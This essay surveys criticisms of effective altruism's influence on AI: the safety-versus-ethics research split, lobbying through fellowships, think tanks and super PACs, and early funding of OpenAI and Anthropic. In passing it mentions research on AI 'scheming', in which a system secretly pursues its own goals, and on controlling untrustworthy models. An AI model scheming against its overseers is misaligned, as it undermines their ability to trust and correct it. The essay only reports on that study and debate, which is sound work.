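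Another of their results does not fit the idea that fear of extinction has taken over research. Only 28 of the safety papers were about deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy models. Almost three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. This work also helps companies sell reliable products.

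These three studies show that the literature is divided, but not that funding divided it, because none of them compared papers by who had paid for them. Roytburg and Miller mention separate "funding streams" as one thing that sustains the divide, but they have no data on grants. Differences in method could have kept the fields apart regardless of funding. About 10 per cent of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's set used data from human participants, against 1 per cent of the safety papers, and someone trained to interview patients has little reason to write a paper with someone trained to inspect a model's internal calculations. Most recent safety papers also seem to come from outside the donors' network. Testing the accusation would require comparing individual researchers' topics and co-authors before and after they received a grant.

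### Insularity and the reply to it

The sociologists' other complaint is that AI safety researchers mostly answer to one another. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, made the same argument at length. Many researchers publish their findings first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work in alignment research must earn the trust of existing members to join the Forum. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit to ordinary conferences, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they did not know how to write a machine learning paper or were too busy.

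Personal ties make this worse. Safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often work with, live with and date one another, and some of their friends and partners work at the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests those companies' models, has hired people from the companies and from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith, but people acting in good faith can still make the same mistakes as the rest of their group. One team of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to ape language research from fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. The team noted that most of the papers on scheming were by a small, close-knit set of authors who were already convinced that very powerful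 AI was near.

Defenders reply that peer review is too slow. Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing in computer science is also poor, with some overworked reviewers using ChatGPT to do it, and machine learning researchers now post papers online before review. Forum posts are free to read and can attract detailed criticism within days. This is a good defence of publishing quickly, but a weaker one of publishing only where friends will read it, since a researcher can post a result online and then submit it to a conference.

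Safety research has become common at the main conferences. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Over the six years, 97 per cent of the papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Outside reviewers therefore see more of the research. The growth is weaker evidence that the original community has changed its habits, because most of the new authors seem to come from elsewhere.

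The critics have also had trouble with peer review. The editors of the First Monday issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the authors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had complained that some papers generalised too much about people. The editors saw these complaints as pressure not to criticise the computing community. They may have been right, but a safety researcher could give much the same reason for preferring LessWrong.

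### Whether one worry crowds out the other

The charge of distraction assumes that attention is limited, so talk of extinction leaves less of it for discrimination or surveillance. Some prominent people have encouraged this view. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

The public does not seem to reason like this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read warnings of catastrophe stayed just as worried about present harms, and participants were more concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, notes that Hoes is an unlikely ally because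 she referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. In a University of Zurich statement, she concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Research on AI ethics grew alongside safety research. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a rise from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all papers, even as safety overtook ethics. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had stayed small.

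Competition for money is harder to assess because these studies do not track what funders spend on AI ethics. The largest safety donors were mostly choosing between AI and causes such as malaria, farm animals and pandemics. If Moskovitz and Tuna had decided against AI safety in 2016, the money would probably have gone to one of those causes, and very little would have gone to research on biased algorithms. Governments and universities are different because they fund both kinds of work and may follow whatever subject is prominent.

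Ahmed's version of the charge is about policymakers. She told Hendrix that they have little time, and that when they invite people to talk about speculative dangers, they put off problems for which others have already proposed testable solutions. A survey of the public cannot refute this, because voters can worry about two problems at once more easily than policymakers can find time for both.

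## The case that it became a political lobby

Like Ahmed, some investors, AI executives and Republican politicians object to effective altruists' access to government, but they do so because they fear regulation. They say a few wealthy donors put staff into government offices and paid think tanks to supply arguments for new rules. They argue that these rules would cost a company like OpenAI or Anthropic little but could put a start-up out of business. This is usually called "regulatory capture", in which part of an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

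### Who makes the charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because they could profit from selling illegal liquor. For AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe it is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source models. Andreessen thought the bootleggers often get what they want, and he suspected that anyone with a salary or grant for warning about AI was one of them.

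David Sacks, another venture capitalist, also made this charge while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Khosla had made a different complaint during the OpenAI crisis, and as an investor in OpenAI he might even have gained from rules that protected established companies.

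Senator Ted Cruz wrote in a September 2024 letter to the think tank RAND that President Biden's executive order on AI would "protect powerful and established AI companies" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Much of the letter is about a different accusation, that the administration wanted to censor speech.

Andreessen and Sacks also have an interest in the outcome, because their firms invest in companies that would have to follow the rules. That is a reason to check their evidence, most of which comes from two Politico investigations in late 2023.

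### The Horizon fellows

The first investigation, in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge for policy jobs. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main allies on AI had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who backed plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

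Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the arrangement in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy initially housed the project and paid almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks, then talked to offices and think tanks until both sides found a match. Placements lasted one or two years, and Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. The fellow and the host chose the work, which did not have to concern AI. One fellow helped run a federal programme of free covid tests and masks.

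Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions and gave fellows none to promote. It also turned down donors who seemed to want a particular policy outcome. These rules limit what donors can ask for, but they don't stop fellows from acting on beliefs they already hold. A foundation that wants more people in government who worry about advanced AI doesn't need to give instructions if enough applicants share that worry.

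The best evidence of political lobbying concerns export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists favour. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified one fellow from the nonprofit, Horizon, who had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied them at the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped. But national security hawks want the same controls, so Banks may not have needed persuading. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubt both export controls and effective altruism, and the newspaper noted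 that some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon had placed fellows with both parties, nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its donors are also mixed, though Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023 alone. The Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund was an early supporter. If that is the family of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, then one of Horizon's first donors later helped pay for the campaign against AI regulation. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that lists Joe Lonsdale among the campaign's contributors.

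### RAND, CSET and the executive order

Politico's second investigation, in December, was about RAND's part in the executive order that Biden had signed on 30 October. The order's fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. According to Cruz, Politico found that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for that section. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, with initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz adds that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee in September. RAND probably had considerable influence, but it had made those six recommendations openly, at a public hearing.

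Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024 and later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. With the $2.5 million of May 2025 listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, the five gifts total $27 million. In each case, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy was backing a person whose judgement it trusted, which left it less room to dictate conclusions and made its choice of person matter a great deal.

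Matheny was the founding director of CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and sat on Horizon's board. Until December 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Cruz's letter treats him as a current trustee. It also calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controlled it. Open Philanthropy did have a financial link to Anthropic, because its main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in the company's first funding round in 2021.

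The Washington Examiner's later story, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), is based on that investment. While in the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became a main designer of the chip export limits, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time in office. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

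### Newsrooms

The same donors pay for journalism. Coefficient Giving has supported Transformer, and Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also places reporting fellows at other outlets. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses both donors' support in the text. Tarbell refuses money from frontier AI companies and, for now, from their employees.

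Transformer has published stories that its funders' allies would have disliked. In April 2026 it revealed that the best-known gift to the campaign for AI regulation could not be spent on election advertising, and suggested that the campaign might be a "paper tiger". But a few such stories cannot show what its reporters choose to leave out. A donor who believes AI is dangerous can also increase coverage of the danger without interfering in any article, by paying for more reporters to cover it.

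### Campaign money

Election spending is the most openly political part of the story and the least connected to effective altruism. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would take Sacks's position on regulation and support friendly politicians in both parties. To oppose Leading the Future, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs for each party.

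| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known gifts | $25 million each from Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | $40 million from Anthropic, none of it for elections |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
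| Biggest primary fight | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Main general election results | Lost all three of its competitive races | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |

The fundraising totals come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (both 2026). Carson told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 per cent of public opinion than $100 million and 15 per cent.

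In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million to Public First Action. News outlets assumed that it would pay for campaign advertisements, and neither the company nor the recipient corrected them. Two months later, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed that the money could not be used to influence elections, after reporters asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July and stated the restriction plainly in its announcement. The restriction is blurry in practice, because Public First Action could still run an advertisement that praised a congressman by name and asked voters to call him.

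Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally put $1 million into the Public First network. By March, Anthropic employees had also given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates, according to Transformer, including Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

Bores's Democratic primary in June was the most expensive contest between the two networks, which spent $50.7 million on primaries altogether. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures in the table for that race, which add up to slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal records.

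Both networks then spent much more cautiously. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race went to the Republican Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina's Senate race. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists two more defeats, in House races in Montana and North Carolina. Public First's results differed by party. The Democrats it supported won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while the Republicans it supported lost twice in Texas and once each in Alabama and Florida. The Florida winner was a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. The only Republican who won with Public First's support was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First had spent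 its $263,000 on him in the primary.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) is too generous in saying that safety PACs "won big". Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and a candidate's party would have predicted these results better than who paid for the advertisements. Hashim himself thinks that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The election may still change the politics of AI, because members of Congress now have less reason to fear Leading the Future.

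### How large the lobby is

Defenders of the funded groups reply that fellowships are normal in Washington and that the industry spends far more. The first point is true. A 1970 law lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the federal government, and Buchanan points out that both Biden and Trump used it to hire AI experts. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. But the practice has critics regardless of who pays. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) objected when Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid staff salaries at the White House science office, because Schmidt had investments in AI.

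The reply about money holds for lobbying. Lazzaro puts the combined federal lobbying bill of five big technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) at almost $69 million for 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy paid for that year's class of fellows. Counting think tanks narrows the gap, since CSET alone received an average of $32 million a year from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, close to half of what the five companies spent on lobbying. Neither sum was only for influencing AI rules, since the companies also lobby on tax and antitrust, and CSET does a good deal of ordinary research.

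The reply fails for elections. Gage counts $44.4 million in direct spending by super PACs that favour AI regulation and $27.9 million by those that oppose it. Leading the Future had raised more but finished with over $20 million unspent. But the $44.4 million includes spending by groups backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who have little to do with effective altruism and mostly want to make the industry's money politically damaging for candidates to accept.

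Anthropic's role also makes it hard to describe this as a movement standing up to an industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen. From outside, the two networks look like rival factions of one industry.

### From funded to captured

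To show capture, the critics need evidence, beyond a list of grants, that the recipients served their donors' interests when they would otherwise have acted differently, and that the resulting rules protected established companies.

Critics have shown that Open Philanthropy wanted government to take advanced AI seriously and supported people who agreed. Nobody has produced an instruction from the donor or identified a RAND analyst or Horizon fellow who changed position after a grant. Choosing whom to fund still gives a foundation power. If it pays for many of the experts available to a senator's office, the senator will hear its view more often, even if every expert is honest.

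The record on disclosure is mixed. Open Philanthropy published the amounts and purposes of its gifts to RAND on its own website, though Lazzaro described its influence as covert. The campaign groups have been less open. When Transformer asked Public First Action in April 2026 how much it had raised and how much of that it could spend on elections, the group's spokesperson gave no figures. Its filings at that point showed a single $50,000 contribution to one of its super PACs.

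The strongest evidence against the critics is the content of the rules. The executive order's reporting duty for general models began at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used in training at the time. This contradicts Cruz's claim that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering, an AI model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, uses the same threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A typical start-up would be exempt from both. The companies that had to comply were the ones the rules supposedly protected, and any benefit they got from the order was short-lived, since Trump revoked it in January 2025.

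The critics can answer that computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today may cover much smaller ones later. They have a better case against licensing, which Blumenthal supported and Altman had recommended to the Senate in May 2023. A company with a large legal department can wait for a licence more easily than a new company can. The same worry applies to Anthropic's current proposals, which would eventually let governments slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

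OpenAI president Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the network that opposes strict rules. This counts against the theory that such rules protect established companies, because if they did, he should have welcomed them. The rules could still help Anthropic in particular, because it has built its reputation on safety. That would be a narrower charge than the one Andreessen and Cruz made in 2023 and 2024, when the supposed winners included OpenAI.

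### The new wealth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and its founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Within a day, two writers had attacked the movement that might receive it. In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), the British philosopher Kathleen Stock jokes about "John Stuart Millionaire", private jets and designer handbags. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) calls the new millionaires "very weird people", but neither the jokes nor this description is relevant to whether they will spend the money well.

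Stock's argument is that people who judge actions by their total benefit can easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is good for the world. Critics of the movement have already seen this reasoning used to justify mansions as a way to attract richer donors. The argument applies more strongly to politics. An Anthropic employee who pays for a campaign for AI safeguards may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe and may also own shares that the safeguards would make more valuable, and that person cannot reliably tell by introspection which motive is stronger. But investors in Leading the Future face the same temptation, except that their theory is about innovation rather than extinction.

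Shultz makes a better point about the Amodeis' candour. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and that the term seemed outdated. Her 2017 wedding website had described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism", and Shultz cites a New York Times investigation that traced her brother's involvement back to 2008. People can leave a movement, and Dario Amodei has said that he sympathises with much of it but doesn't consider himself a member. Still, a fuller account of those ties would help voters and legislators who want to know what the company's political money is for. Shultz also complains that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go. That is true of any large donor, and it becomes a public matter when the money goes into writing laws.

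## The case that it helped start the AI race

Some of effective altruism's harshest critics share its belief that advanced AI could kill everyone. They argue that the movement helped create this danger because its donors funded the companies now racing to build such systems, its researchers went to work for them, and its approval made them look responsible.

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka (2023) wrote that his community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have preferred a world with none of the three, though he felt "quite uncertain" about it. He came to this view while running an office for the people he was criticising. He and his colleagues opened it in Berkeley in August 2021 for work on existential risk, and 500 to 600 people used it before they closed it in March 2023.

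Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development from the start while giving safety as the reason. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she blames "a serious courage problem" among effective altruists, who she says are afraid of opposing AI companies or losing the legitimacy of being associated with them.

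The case is weakest for DeepMind, which began in 2010, before effective altruism had a name. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor, and Tallinn later bought a stake of about 1 per cent, so any blame belongs to the older circle around Yudkowsky. The movement has much closer links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with a larger proposal. OpenAI could spend the money on anything. In return Karnofsky would join its board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

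Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain influence over OpenAI. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its staff wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more say over how it went than any group that worked only on the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and for serious study of future policy problems. The forecast about OpenAI's importance was good, but it was harder to predict whether a board seat would give Open Philanthropy much influence.

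Open Philanthropy also disclosed unusually close ties to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing the conflict of interest did not remove it, since Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, including these two.

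The grant drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI had little need for the money and that the real benefit was a prominent safety funder's approval. That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI, which had worked on AI safety for far longer, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

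Karnofsky's seat soon became more important than Open Philanthropy could have expected. When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI listed Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky as the remaining directors. Karnofsky was the only one who had not co-founded OpenAI, and he was still on the board in 2019 when it created the for-profit partnership and Microsoft invested. It is hard to find out what he changed. A participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, who had read messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, said Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns". The participant gave no examples and was unsure what could legally be shared.

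### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The table sets the grant beside other early money for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Elon Musk, until 2020 | $38 million | Gift |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Over $20 million | Gift |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $30 million | Gift, with a board seat |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | Investment |
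| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, 2021 | $124 million | Investment |
| Anthropic | FTX, 2022 | $500 million | Investment, without votes |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 2023–2024 | $8 billion | Investment |

The figures for Musk and Altman come from the 2026 trial, as reported in KTVU's *Live updates*. Together with Open Philanthropy's grant, they total at least $88 million, so the grant made up at most about a third of OpenAI's donations. John Coates, a Harvard law professor and one of OpenAI's expert witnesses, said the nonprofit had started with $60 million, which must exclude some of these donations. Microsoft's first investment was 33 times the size of the grant.

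OpenAI had already existed for more than a year when Open Philanthropy made its grant in March 2017. The participant who had talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and set up its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors would have given more. If so, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure.

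Someone else in the same discussion objected that research is partly luck. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each big experiment costs $1 million and has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing an impressive model, adding $30 million to the $58 million from Musk and Altman raises the chance of at least one success from 44 to 59 per cent. Adding it to $1 billion makes almost no difference. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI research company, replied that investors will pay for a good story and modest progress, so OpenAI did not need one dramatic success to raise more. OpenAI could also, in theory, have drawn on up to $1 billion that its original backers had pledged.

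The pledge is a weak argument, because the backers evidently paid only a small part of it, and Musk, the largest known donor, left the board within a year of the grant. The point about investors is stronger, because Microsoft was looking for a way to keep up with Google and OpenAI had some of the best researchers in the field. The grant probably made OpenAI's next two years easier, and might have paid for an experiment that mattered, but it is very unlikely to have decided whether the company survived.

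Hoffman's point about approval is harder to rebut by citing sums of money. A young researcher who worried about AI in 2017 could see that the field's largest funder had put its director on OpenAI's board and reasonably conclude that working there was good.

### Anthropic's first investors

The movement's donors got involved much earlier at Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested, on Karnofsky's advice according to Ellen. About a year later, Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX bought $500 million of shares, nearly seventeen times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The shares carried no votes, so they gave FTX no formal influence.

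Tallinn answered Ellen's criticism on LessWrong. He wrote that without him and Moskovitz, Anthropic's founders could certainly have started the company and raised as much money at least as easily, "perhaps even at a better valuation". He thought they chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He also thought it plausible that having such investors had helped them recruit. Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere.

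Tallinn has an obvious interest in this answer, but even his critic half agrees with it, so it is probably right about the first round. It is less convincing for the FTX money. FTX paid months before ChatGPT showed how valuable such systems could be, and Amazon's billions came only afterwards. In April 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that it needed to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than any then available. For a company with plans on that scale, $500 million was a big head start. Of the payments in the table by people connected with effective altruism, this one is the most likely to have changed the pace of the race. But Bankman-Fried made it through his exchange rather than his charitable fund, and he may have wanted the profit as much as anything else.

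Tallinn described his general policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". If AI advances quickly, his shares gain value, so he has more to give away when safety work is most urgent. He admitted that the investment might look like an endorsement. This "definitely" gave him pause, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. But when he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest, he did not "see it being obviously better".

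He also conceded that his critics had a fair point under functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. If only Dai declines, somebody else buys the shares and nothing changes, but a company that recruits on its reputation for safety may struggle to get going if every investor, researcher and adviser with the same worry declines. Ellen thinks they should have agreed to decline together, but recognised that they would then have lost any influence over Anthropic's founders, who might have gone ahead anyway.

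### Safety research that made better products

The critics' best evidence is about people rather than money. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how researchers who wanted to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful.

In February 2018, Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to build AGI elsewhere, and he seemed to want to build it fast in case somebody worse got there first. Josh Achiam, a researcher, testified in 2026 that he had called this reckless and that Musk had called him a jackass. Amodei then gave Achiam a golden trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". About two years later, Amodei was leading the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, when other researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. According to Ngo, Amodei was partly trying to increase OpenAI's lead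 over China.

Amodei's other reason came from safety research. Christiano, Amodei and their colleagues had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. They first tried it on simple simulated tasks. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values, which meant building a bigger one. In January 2020 his group published its "scaling laws", which showed how performance improved with more data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Four of the paper's authors were among Anthropic's seven founders.

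Human feedback then made the big models much easier to use. OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. WebGPT trained a model to look things up online, and some safety researchers joined the project because they hoped this would make models more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

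The same thing happened elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads alignment research at Resolution, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and persuaded his new colleagues to take large language models seriously. He helped start DeepMind's first one, then led work on a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who had doubted the method would work, later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as alignment research.

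Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, citing OpenAI's own comparison and Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had no such training and behaved erratically. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because, as another safety researcher, Beth Barnes, noted, OpenAI had trained the model to please the kind of people who then judged it. Any company selling a chatbot would also have looked for a way to make it follow instructions. Safety researchers probably sped this up, but someone else would very likely have found a workable method within a few years.

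Scaling may have been the bigger contribution. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but that executives refused until ChatGPT frightened them. She concludes that only OpenAI could have started the race. Ngo thinks she gives too little weight to the falling cost of computing, which would eventually have let someone else try. Both could be partly right, since Google's hesitation suggests only that such models would have come later without OpenAI. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

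Effective altruism would account for only part of that delay. Christiano identified with the movement, but Amodei says he is not a member. Alec Radford built the first GPT with Sutskever, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had their own reasons for supporting the push to build larger models.

### The argument from overhang

Some safety researchers argued that it might be safer to advance AI quickly and use up the easy gains early. If developers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, they build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that somebody could later apply all at once. Progress would then come in a sudden jump, leaving little time to react. Christiano and Altman both made versions of this argument.

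Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whichever part of AI they were working on. One person could defend better algorithms by saying that chips were the real limit, and another could defend more investment by saying that something other than money was. If everyone does this, nothing is left to slow progress down. Heavy demand from AI companies also pays for more chips, which raises the limit. Ngo stopped believing Altman when he learned of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have created the surplus that Altman had warned about.

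Ngo complains that researchers who meant to advance safety faster than capability often did the opposite, and that their arguments were too flexible for anyone to notice. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, replied in the comments on Ngo's essay. He agreed that many of the examples had increased investment, but thought this was almost unavoidable because a model that does what people want is also easier to sell. He also wanted the benefits to be properly counted. Today's models mostly don't cause havoc, they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they can help with safety research. Marks thinks each of these could easily have turned out worse. These benefits are real, but Ngo answered that some may be luck, and it is unclear how many depended on safety researchers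 working inside the companies.

### Going to work for the companies

The movement of staff has continued. By MATS's own figures, about eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. This ratio is reassuring only if the two kinds of work are clearly separate, and Ngo's history suggests that they often are not.

When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, Elmore commented "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview with her. She has since gone through a list of alleged enablers, including Yudkowsky and the host himself, on Shapira's podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

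Carlsmith had anticipated much of the criticism. He took the job to help write the document describing how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave, which he thought was suitable work for a philosopher. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks the only good excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else will do it otherwise. He still believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier company can set safety standards, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. Comparing the world with and without it, he wrote, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case." He was not certain, and wrote that if he came to see the move as a mistake, he hoped he would admit it and leave.

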